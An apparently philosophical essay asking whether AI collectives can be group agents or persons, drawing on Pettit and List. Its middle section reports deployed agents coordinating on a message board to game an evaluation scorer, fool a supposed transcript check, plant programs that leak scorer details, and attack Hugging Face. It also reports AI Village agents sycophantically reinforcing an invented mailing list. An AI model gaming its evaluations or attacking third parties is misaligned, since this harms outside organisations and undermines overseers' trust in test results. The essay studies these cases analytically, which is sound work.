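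People would still have to judge which repairs were wrong, and they won't always agree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that annotators can reasonably differ over which step caused a failure, because they assume different things about how the system should have done the task. The operator could therefore ask several judges and report the range of their answers. The experiment's results could also vary by topic. If a collective resolved nearly every contradiction about response times but hardly any about backups, we would have good reason to explain its repairs by its beliefs, but not to explain its deletions that way.

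## Observation of deployed AI collectives

Some AI collectives have worked for days or weeks outside controlled experiments and left records detailed enough to compare with the three conditions. The largest formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

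In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to the records and could remove confidential details from what they published.

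### What the agents on the message board shared

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many also had impossible tasks, because a weakness in a program doesn't always allow an attack. So they began looking together for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them.

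Nobody had assigned this goal. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right, since the agents wanted a passing score and no longer cared how they got it.

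Some beliefs on the board changed with the evidence. On 9 July, an agent reported that its working environment had crashed and reset. Others suggested that such resets happened when an agent ran out of computer memory. But as resets became more common, many agents reported that they had been using very little memory, and fewer agents accepted the explanation. A single agent would hardly have seen enough resets on its own to test it. One agent later set up an automatic log so that the others would know exactly when a reset occurred.

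Another of the agents' beliefs was false, and they never corrected it. Within hours, they could work out the answers they had to submit. But from reading a paper about ExploitGym, they had concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had found those answers. They spent days trying to fool this check instead of submitting their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check.

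The agents' mistaken belief that the check existed doesn't show that they were irrational, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and so couldn't report its score. Their belief is also a good candidate for a group belief. Agents told newcomers about the check, warned them not to look at answers they weren't supposed to have, and divided up work assuming the check existed. If one agent had privately begun to doubt it, the others would probably have carried on as before.

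The agents found a partial way to learn what happened after a submission. An agent could leave behind a small program that would message the board when the scorer ran, though the agent itself gained nothing from this. The idea lapsed after some early attempts, until a coordinating agent revived it and put a series of other agents in charge. Those agents recruited volunteers that were close to the end of their runs. About a dozen agents seem to have helped with one volunteer's program, which eventually reported to the board part of the command that started the scorer. No agent could have collected and used this evidence alone.

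### How they divided the work

The coordinating agent had joined about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The coordinator chose three general approaches to the scoring problem and sent out hundreds of assignments. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

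Still, it was much less central than the planner in the web service. Even while it was active, other agents made about nine in ten assignments, and any agent could ignore an assignment or start its own project.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a project, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate considered how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed not to write there for the time being.

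In another case, an agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. (Whether a collective with such rules could answer for the harm it does is a separate question.)

These episodes are good evidence of processing, because the outcome depended on a rule that several agents recognised. The rules didn't always work, though. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked everyone to hold off, but someone changed its work anyway.

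### One agent, or many with the same problem?

For about a day and a half, most of the activity on the board went towards the coordinator's three approaches. Then, on 11 July, an agent posted a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents left their projects to join the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part.

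No plan therefore held for the whole board throughout the incident, but the goal lasted longer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about it. Only 25 joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the difference is large. The board seems to have changed direction mainly because its members read the same news and drew similar conclusions.

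That doesn't require a group agent. Each agent had to get past the scorer, so each had its own reason to want information about the scorer. Also, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, and copies can have the same idea independently. For example, two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without the second agent knowing about the first mailbox. Nobody used the first mailbox, but other agents copied the second. So a habit that appears all over the board may have spread through it or may come from the agents' shared training.

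The agents' sacrifices are harder to explain by self-interest. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and would mostly benefit others. One agent with a large remaining budget wondered whether it was worth ending its run for the team, and agreed to do so after others urged it. But it also reasoned that its own chances were probably close to zero already. And wanting to help one's peers is still an individual's motive, as it is for the villagers who dig a well together.

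The 1,200 agents together were more like a field of research than a laboratory. A field has accepted findings, conventions and influential figures, and its members may all switch to a new topic in the same week, but it has no procedure for deciding what to do as a whole. A laboratory has such a procedure, and so did the team that lost its file. It had an owner, a rule about who could write, and an accepted way to break that rule in an emergency. If there were group agents on the board, they were probably teams like this one.

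The agents using an earlier message board didn't even have a common problem. OpenAI traces the board to May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents discovered such notes and began adding their own requests. At that stage, the notes carried information from one agent to another, but the agents as a group weren't trying to bring about any outcome, so they failed the motivation condition.

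### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public project in which AI models pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent has its own computer and memory, and all share a group chat. In the spring of 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

During the preparations, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.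 According to Tekofsky, this took more than eight hours of every agent's time.

There was no single record of the contact list that all four agents consulted, which is a reason to doubt that the group itself falsely believed it had one. An organiser later corrected the agents about some sign-ups they thought they had lost. In a message quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, he suggested that one agent had invented the sign-ups and that all the agents had then recorded them in memory. If the contact list spread in the same way, each agent had its own false belief with a common origin, as in the controlled studies of shared false memories, and these four beliefs are enough to explain the search.

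The group does help explain why the error lasted. Each agent could take the others' searching as a sign that there was something to find, and the empty file looked like further evidence. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief. AI Digest could have tested whether the group was sustaining it by deleting the list from one agent's memory and checking whether the others put it back. Without such a test, the simplest explanation is that four agents made the same mistake and encouraged one another in it. The false belief about the scorer is more plausibly a group belief, because agents on the message board assigned one another different jobs based on it.

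The Village's agents did hold their event. They wrote the story, made a website and a sign-up form, and found a volunteer host, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco. But some of the most important corrections came from outside. The agents spent weeks looking for a venue, with an imaginary budget, until the organisers told them to give up and choose a park. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made pictures for the story that the others never used, even after it emailed one to all of them. The collective had a goal and pursued it for a month, but it was poor at using what its members knew and made.

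The collective also had no real planner. In AI Digest's counts for an early group of models, only o3 gave the other models noticeably more instructions than it received from them, a difference of about 0.4 an hour.

Tekofsky also reports that when a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals alone, it was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This suggests that how the members worked together contributed little to the Village's successes. The Village could still be a group agent, since a committee may be one even if it performs no better than its best member.

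### Fifty workflows under one engineer

Collectives built for a particular job raise a different doubt, about how much the builder contributes. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported on moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The work took 11 days and involved about 50 workflows and 535,496 lines of code, with one engineer supervising.

The goal came from outside the collective, but by Pettit's standard it could still be the collective's own. Who made the corrections matters more. If code that failed a test went back to the workflows, and they found and repaired the fault, the collective was correcting itself. If the engineer read each failure and decided what to try next, the engineer was doing much of the processing, like the operator who copies reports between four chat windows. The project could have reached its speed and size either way.

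### Accidents that work like experiments

We could test whether a collective's organisation matters by removing one link and leaving everything else the same. AI Digest did something close to this with a competition in which the Village's agents played computer games. When the agents could use the group chat, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and got higher scores. When AI Digest repeated the competition without letting them share information, each agent stuck with the first game it had found. The chat therefore changed what the agents did, but they were still competing, so learning from one another didn't make them a group agent.

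In the Hugging Face incident, the interruptions were accidental or had other purposes. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, which erased all the messages. Agents had built new boards by the end of 8 July. This resembles a company recovering after a fire in its archive, except that the agents recovered only the practice of using a board, not the old findings. OpenAI points out that the model behind the new board had trained while agents were using the earlier one. The habit may therefore have survived in the model, in which case it belonged to the individual agents and not to any collective.

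A more severe interruption came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The collective may have needed its coordinators to function, but the loss of many ordinary members could also explain the drop, as could the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer. We can't tell which mattered most.

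Some coordination continued. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began cryptographically signing important messages to prove who had sent them. Later agents that rediscovered the board adopted the practice. It has some of the internal robustness that Pettit requires, because it passed to members who had no part in creating it. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

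Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board. They didn't compare them with the agents that never found it, which were most of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If agents with the same model, similar budgets and equally impossible tasks tried much the same things alone, the board mattered less than it seems. If they soon gave up, the board probably helped to sustain the goal as well as the attack.

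Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. This matters for group agency because the agents constantly wrote about teams, owners and deadlines, and a language model can pick up such words from ordinary workplace writing. An agent's behavior is better evidence, such as when it waits for the owner or gives up a plan because of a veto, even though it could have gone ahead.

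Who reports such cases, and why, is also a reason for caution. OpenAI was investigating its own failure and chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine. These outside investigators took no payment, but say they chose some wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A collective that does its job without incident is also less likely to be reported than one that breaks into another company. Tekofsky calls the events in the Village "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often it does.

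A controlled version of the Hugging Face incident would run the same agents twice in a closed simulation, once with a message board and once without. OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted researchers' access to it, so for now nobody can repeat the incident with the same agents.

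## Evidence from conversation: when a group agent is also a person

Pettit distinguishes persons from other agents by their ability to speak for themselves and make commitments that others can hold them to. A group person is a group agent with this ability. An operator can ask the web service what it believes, and can also ask it to promise something, whereas the robot on the table is an agent that can't answer questions or make promises.

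### Reporting, avowing and promising

Pettit explains commitment in terms of the excuses a speaker gives up. Suppose Dana tells a friend that she intends to come to Saturday's rehearsal, and then stays at home. If she was only reporting her intention, as she might report somebody else's, she can excuse herself by saying either that she misread her own mind or that she changed it after they spoke. Both excuses are so easy to give that her friend has little reason to rely on her words.

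Dana can make her words more credible by giving up an excuse. If she *avows* the intention to come, she can no longer say she misread herself, though she can still say she changed her mind. If she promises to come, which Pettit calls *pledging*, she gives up both excuses.

People can make up their minds by judging, as well as learn about them by observing. If they could only observe, it would be rash to give up even the first excuse. In a 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pettit imagines creatures much like us who acquire a simple language. One asks another what the animal in the distance is. The second looks carefully and answers "lion", informing itself as well as the first. Such creatures would probably learn to ask themselves questions and answer them with the same deliberate effort. Someone who has just settled a question this way doesn't need evidence about what they believe,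 because their belief is the answer they have reached.

Pettit thinks that human mental life consists of social skills turned inward. He includes making promises, keeping them and holding each other responsible among the practices that people learn from one another.

### How a company gives its word

When a chief executive says that her company will look into a complaint, her words create the company's intention to do so, like those of Hobbes's spokesperson. Pettit concludes that whatever a group's authorised voice says about the group's attitudes is automatically an avowal. The company can't later claim that it misread its own mind, because the executive wasn't relying on evidence about that mind when she spoke.

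A group can also make promises, but only about what it intends to do. A company can promise to deliver on Friday. It can't promise to keep believing that the road is open, because a landslide might close it, or to keep wanting something that may lose its appeal. The company sticks to its intention because other firms will deal more readily with it if it has kept its promises.

Companies also make commitments without saying anything. If everyone expects companies to tell the truth and respect property, and a company doesn't object, others will treat it as having promised to do so. Pettit calls these virtual commitments. Together with explicit promises, they form an image of itself that the company invites others to rely on. Following Hobbes, he calls anything that presents itself in this way a person. He means this in a functional sense, which doesn't imply that a company matters morally for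 its own sake. Companies' personhood is most visible in law, where they sign contracts, sue and are sued. Pettit notes that medieval thinkers already saw guilds and monastic orders this way. He argued similarly twenty years earlier, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, that groups which collectively impose the discipline of reason on themselves are personal as well as intentional subjects.

The capacity for commitment is the last of the five elements of group agency in his 2023 article. The web service has some of them more clearly than others:

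| Element | A company | The web service |
|---|---|---|
| Purposive flexibility | It finds a new supplier when one fails. | It repairs slow queries as well as full disks. |
| Individual acquiescence | Employees knowingly play their parts, willingly or not. | Workers do their assignments, perhaps without knowing about the whole. |
| An authorised voice | Staff act on what the board decides. | Workers act on the planner's entries in the shared memory. |
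| A constructed voice | The board resolves conflicts between its votes. | The planner, or a procedure, resolves conflicts between reports. |
| A capacity for commitment | It signs a contract and honours it. | This depends on where its promises go. |

Pettit thinks a group with the first four elements inevitably has the fifth, because a voice that settles the group's attitudes can also commit the group to them. This is plausible for a company, since employees who hear of a promise usually understand that it concerns them. But the web service could have separate channels for instructions and conversation, so that the workers would carry out every order from the planner but be unaffected by anything it promised the operator in a chat window.

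### Could anything else prove that a group is an agent?

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit claims that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent. His claim rests on a dilemma, which is that when a group seems to be pursuing a goal, either its members intend the group to pursue it or they don't.

If they don't, the members' separate aims can explain the pattern, and there is no need to ascribe a goal to the group. Each apple seller wants only to get rid of their own apples, but the market may seem to want every apple sold because the price falls whenever there is a glut. Drivers who are only trying to get home may block an ambulance at every junction, as if the traffic were determined to stop it.

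If the members intend the group to pursue the goal, they need to settle what the group is aiming at and what it takes to be true, and people settle such things in words. A group with a voice its members follow can use that voice to make agreements with outsiders, so we can talk to it.

A possibility between these options is that something makes people act as a group agent without their knowing it, much as birds may stay in a flock because each automatically keeps close to its neighbours. Pettit assumes that people can't form a group agent this way, because we regard whatever we contribute to a group's purpose as our own action, for which others could in principle hold us responsible.

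The claim still seems too strong if it means that we must hear a group speak. Someone who watched a fire brigade through a telescope for a year, and saw it deal with fires, floods and a broken engine, would have good reason to think it was an agent. Pettit could agree to some extent, because he accepts indirect evidence of dealings with others, and the observer could infer from the brigade's behaviour that its members had agreed on who does what.

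Whether the claim applies to an AI collective depends on its members. In the market and the traffic, people's private aims could explain the group's behavior instead of its supposed goal. The workers in the web service may have no aims beyond their assignments, and nothing like the driver's wish to get home explains why the service recovers from so many different faults. In this respect the service is closer to an ant colony, which Pettit counts as an agent although nobody can talk to it. So we don't need a conversation to rule out private aims, but we still have to rule out the possibility that only the planner wants the service to be fast. Other AI collectives are more like the traffic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had their own test to pass, which explains much of what they did together.

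Conversation is also weaker evidence about AI collectives than about human groups. People usually have to organise themselves before one of them can credibly say "we have decided", but a language model can produce that sentence whether or not the collective it belongs to is organised.

### Why fluent speech is not enough

Pettit wrote in 2014 that no robot could approximate a person's capacities to judge, avow and promise. Chatbots now produce sentences that express judgments, avowals and promises, and it isn't clear whether he would make the same claim today. His recent work does give a reason to doubt that chatbots have these capacities. *Philip Pettit's When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain 2026) describes his latest book as a thought experiment about whether learning to converse could account for the capacities that distinguish the human mind. The creatures in it have to be truthful and careful,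 because others won't be reliable towards a creature that isn't reliable towards them. A model trained on text has learned from people who were under this pressure, but it may never have been under it itself. However, an AI collective that lost its operator's trust whenever it broke its word would be in much the same position as Pettit's creatures, so the thought experiment leaves open whether machines could develop these capacities too.

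A chatbot can say the words of an apology without apologizing. According to Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, a serious apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, while a chatbot merely echoes the sort of thing people say. They call chatbot apologies bullshit. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a special kind of responsibility gap, and a more convincing one than autonomous weapons do, because some critics regard the harm from such weapons as simply accidental. For example, a customer might have a written promise of a refund and find that nobody made it.

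These arguments concern single chatbots. In a collective, the other components can give the speaker's words a force they would otherwise lack. Suppose, though, that the operator talks to the web service through a model that can read the shared memory but can't write to it. When this model says "We think disk 4 caused the slowdown", it is only reporting, and it may have misread the record. If the operator asks it not to restart the database before Friday, and it replies "You have our word", the message never reaches the planner, which restarts the database an hour later. The collective hasn't broken a promise, because it never made one, but the operator can justifiably feel misled.

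Now suppose the speaker's statements go into the shared memory, the planner has to take them into account, and the workers decline orders that conflict with them. The promise then binds the components that could break it. But if the planner starts on Thursday with an empty context, the program must show it what the collective promised on Monday, or the promise will stop binding the collective when the session ends. Companies have this problem too when a salesperson promises something and doesn't tell the warehouse.

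### Testing a collective's word

The operator could test an avowal by raising a question the collective has no view on yet, such as whether the search page or the payment page should be repaired first when both are slow. After the collective answers, the operator would wait a few days, slow both pages and see which one the workers repair first. In other runs, the operator would give the collective reasons for the opposite answer. If the workers repair the payment page first whatever the collective has said, its answers don't settle its priorities.

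To test a promise, the operator needs to give the collective a reason to break it. Suppose the collective promises on Monday not to restart the database before Friday evening. On Wednesday the operator replaces the planner, starts a new session and causes a fault that a restart would fix fastest. The operator does the same in other weeks without asking for a promise. If the collective restarts the database in 18 of 20 weeks without a promise and in 2 of 20 weeks with one, the promise makes a large difference. If it never restarts the database, the promise adds nothing, and a fixed rule may forbid restarts.

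It shouldn't matter if the collective keeps its promise with a software lock, as long as making the promise sets the lock. A company does something similar when it writes a delivery date into its schedule. But a collective that keeps every promise regardless of the consequences would be a bad partner. If customers' orders were disappearing and only a restart could save them, it should ask the operator to release it from the promise.

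The last part of the test is how the collective responds to complaints. After it breaks a promise, the operator complains and checks whether the collective finds the failure in its own records, repairs what it can and changes whatever caused the failure. The operator also complains about a promise the collective kept. If it apologises just as readily, its apologies depend on the operator's tone rather than on what it did.

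The operator would also have to run all three parts on the planner alone. If the planner does just as well without the workers or the shared memory, any person the operator has been talking to is probably the planner.

The records of deployed collectives contain only partial evidence of this kind. The agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack respected some of one another's vetoes and claims of ownership, but these were commitments between members, so they don't show that the collective could make a commitment to an outsider. The AI Village did worse at correction, and spent a long time searching for a contact list that didn't exist.

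### When a group can answer for what it does

Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues from conversability to responsibility in two steps. An agent is conversable if others can reach it, question it and commit it through words. Corporations are conversable agents, and conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions, so corporations are too. List gives three conditions for this fitness:

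- *Moral agency.* The agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- *Knowledge.* It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- *Control.* It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility to an extent that seemed adequate. List calls this a responsibility gap. The gap alone doesn't justify blaming the company, any more than the damage from a hurricane justifies blaming the hurricane. The company must also meet the three conditions. A company can meet the first through bodies such as an ethics committee or a compliance department.

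List argues that a group can become conversable in any way, provided that the group as a whole can respond to reasons. A company can therefore qualify even if it responds to moral reasons only because its employees do. This is a demanding standard for AI collectives. Suppose the planner orders the third worker to free disk space by deleting customers' orders. The second worker objects that this would be wrong, but the program doesn't pass the objection on. The collective then contains a sound moral judgement and acts against it, like a ferry company whose crews send warnings to an office where nobody reads them. Using models with better moral judgement wouldn't help, because the program still wouldn't pass on their objections.

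### Autonomy, guilt and liability

List names Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) as opponents who deny that robots and collective agents can be morally responsible. Their objection, which concerns autonomy, is that even a system with all the right capacities may not be responsible for what it does if others engineered its values. List's own comparison with parents suggests a reply. Parents do a great deal to shape their children, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their children do as adults.

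The comparison is less convincing for the web service, because its operator can rewrite its instructions at any time, and parents have no such control over an adult child. Who can still change the collective's values may matter more than where those values came from. Owners can change a company's aims too, but the company is still bound by the contracts it has already signed. An AI collective would be more accountable if it were still bound by its promises after its instructions changed.

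Thompson (2018), in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, argues that group agents can't be moral agents because they lack moral emotions such as guilt and indignation. A group can form beliefs by inference from its members' beliefs, because beliefs have propositions as their objects and rules of inference connect propositions. But guilt is directed at another agent. If Anna feels guilty towards a customer and Ben feels guilty towards a supplier, there is no rule of inference for working out whom their company feels guilty towards.

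This argument is strongest against groups that get all their attitudes by inference from those of their members, and an engineer doesn't have to build a collective that way. After losing a customer's orders, the collective could record whom it had harmed, apologise, pay compensation and take extra care with that customer's data from then on. Thompson says that wrongdoers communicate guilt and restore normal relations through apologies and reparations. A functionalist could say that whatever state reliably produces this behaviour is guilt, or near enough to guilt for responsibility. People who think guilt has to hurt will disagree. Instructing every model to express regret clearly wouldn't be enough. Thompson reports Mikko Salmela's similar objection to the theory that members can jointly commit themselves to feeling guilty: such a commitment gives them a rule about what to feel, which isn't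 the same as feeling it.

The third dispute is about who pays for the harm AI systems cause. List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on that responsibility. Otherwise people could escape blame by saying that "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects to both options. The first could ban a medical system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors but can't reason morally. The second makes people pay for harms for which, by assumption, they aren't fully responsible. The comment's preferred alternative, at least in medicine, is no-fault insurance, because it compensates victims without blaming anyone.

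According to the comment, companies also differ from AI systems in that a company consists of its members, some of whom have agreed to answer for it, while an AI system has no such members. An AI collective does have members, but these workers own nothing and have agreed to nothing. In practice the operator or developer would hold the money, which the comment treats as ordinary corporate responsibility.

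Customers whose orders vanished can get their money back through insurance, but not an explanation or an assurance that it won't happen again. List mentions a proposal by Winfield and Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's internal states as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. A shared memory with dated entries could partly serve this purpose for a collective. Investigators could then explain what the collective did, but only a conversable collective could explain its own actions and promise to act differently.

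*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) leaves open what AI systems really are and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. It argues that societies can confer these separately. For example, a society could make an AI system subject to sanctions so that others could safely make contracts with it. The web service could hold a deposit that paid the operator whenever the service broke a promise. The deposit would compensate the operator from the start, but it would make the collective itself more answerable only if losing the money changed what the collective did next, for instance by leading the planner to check the record of promises before every restart.
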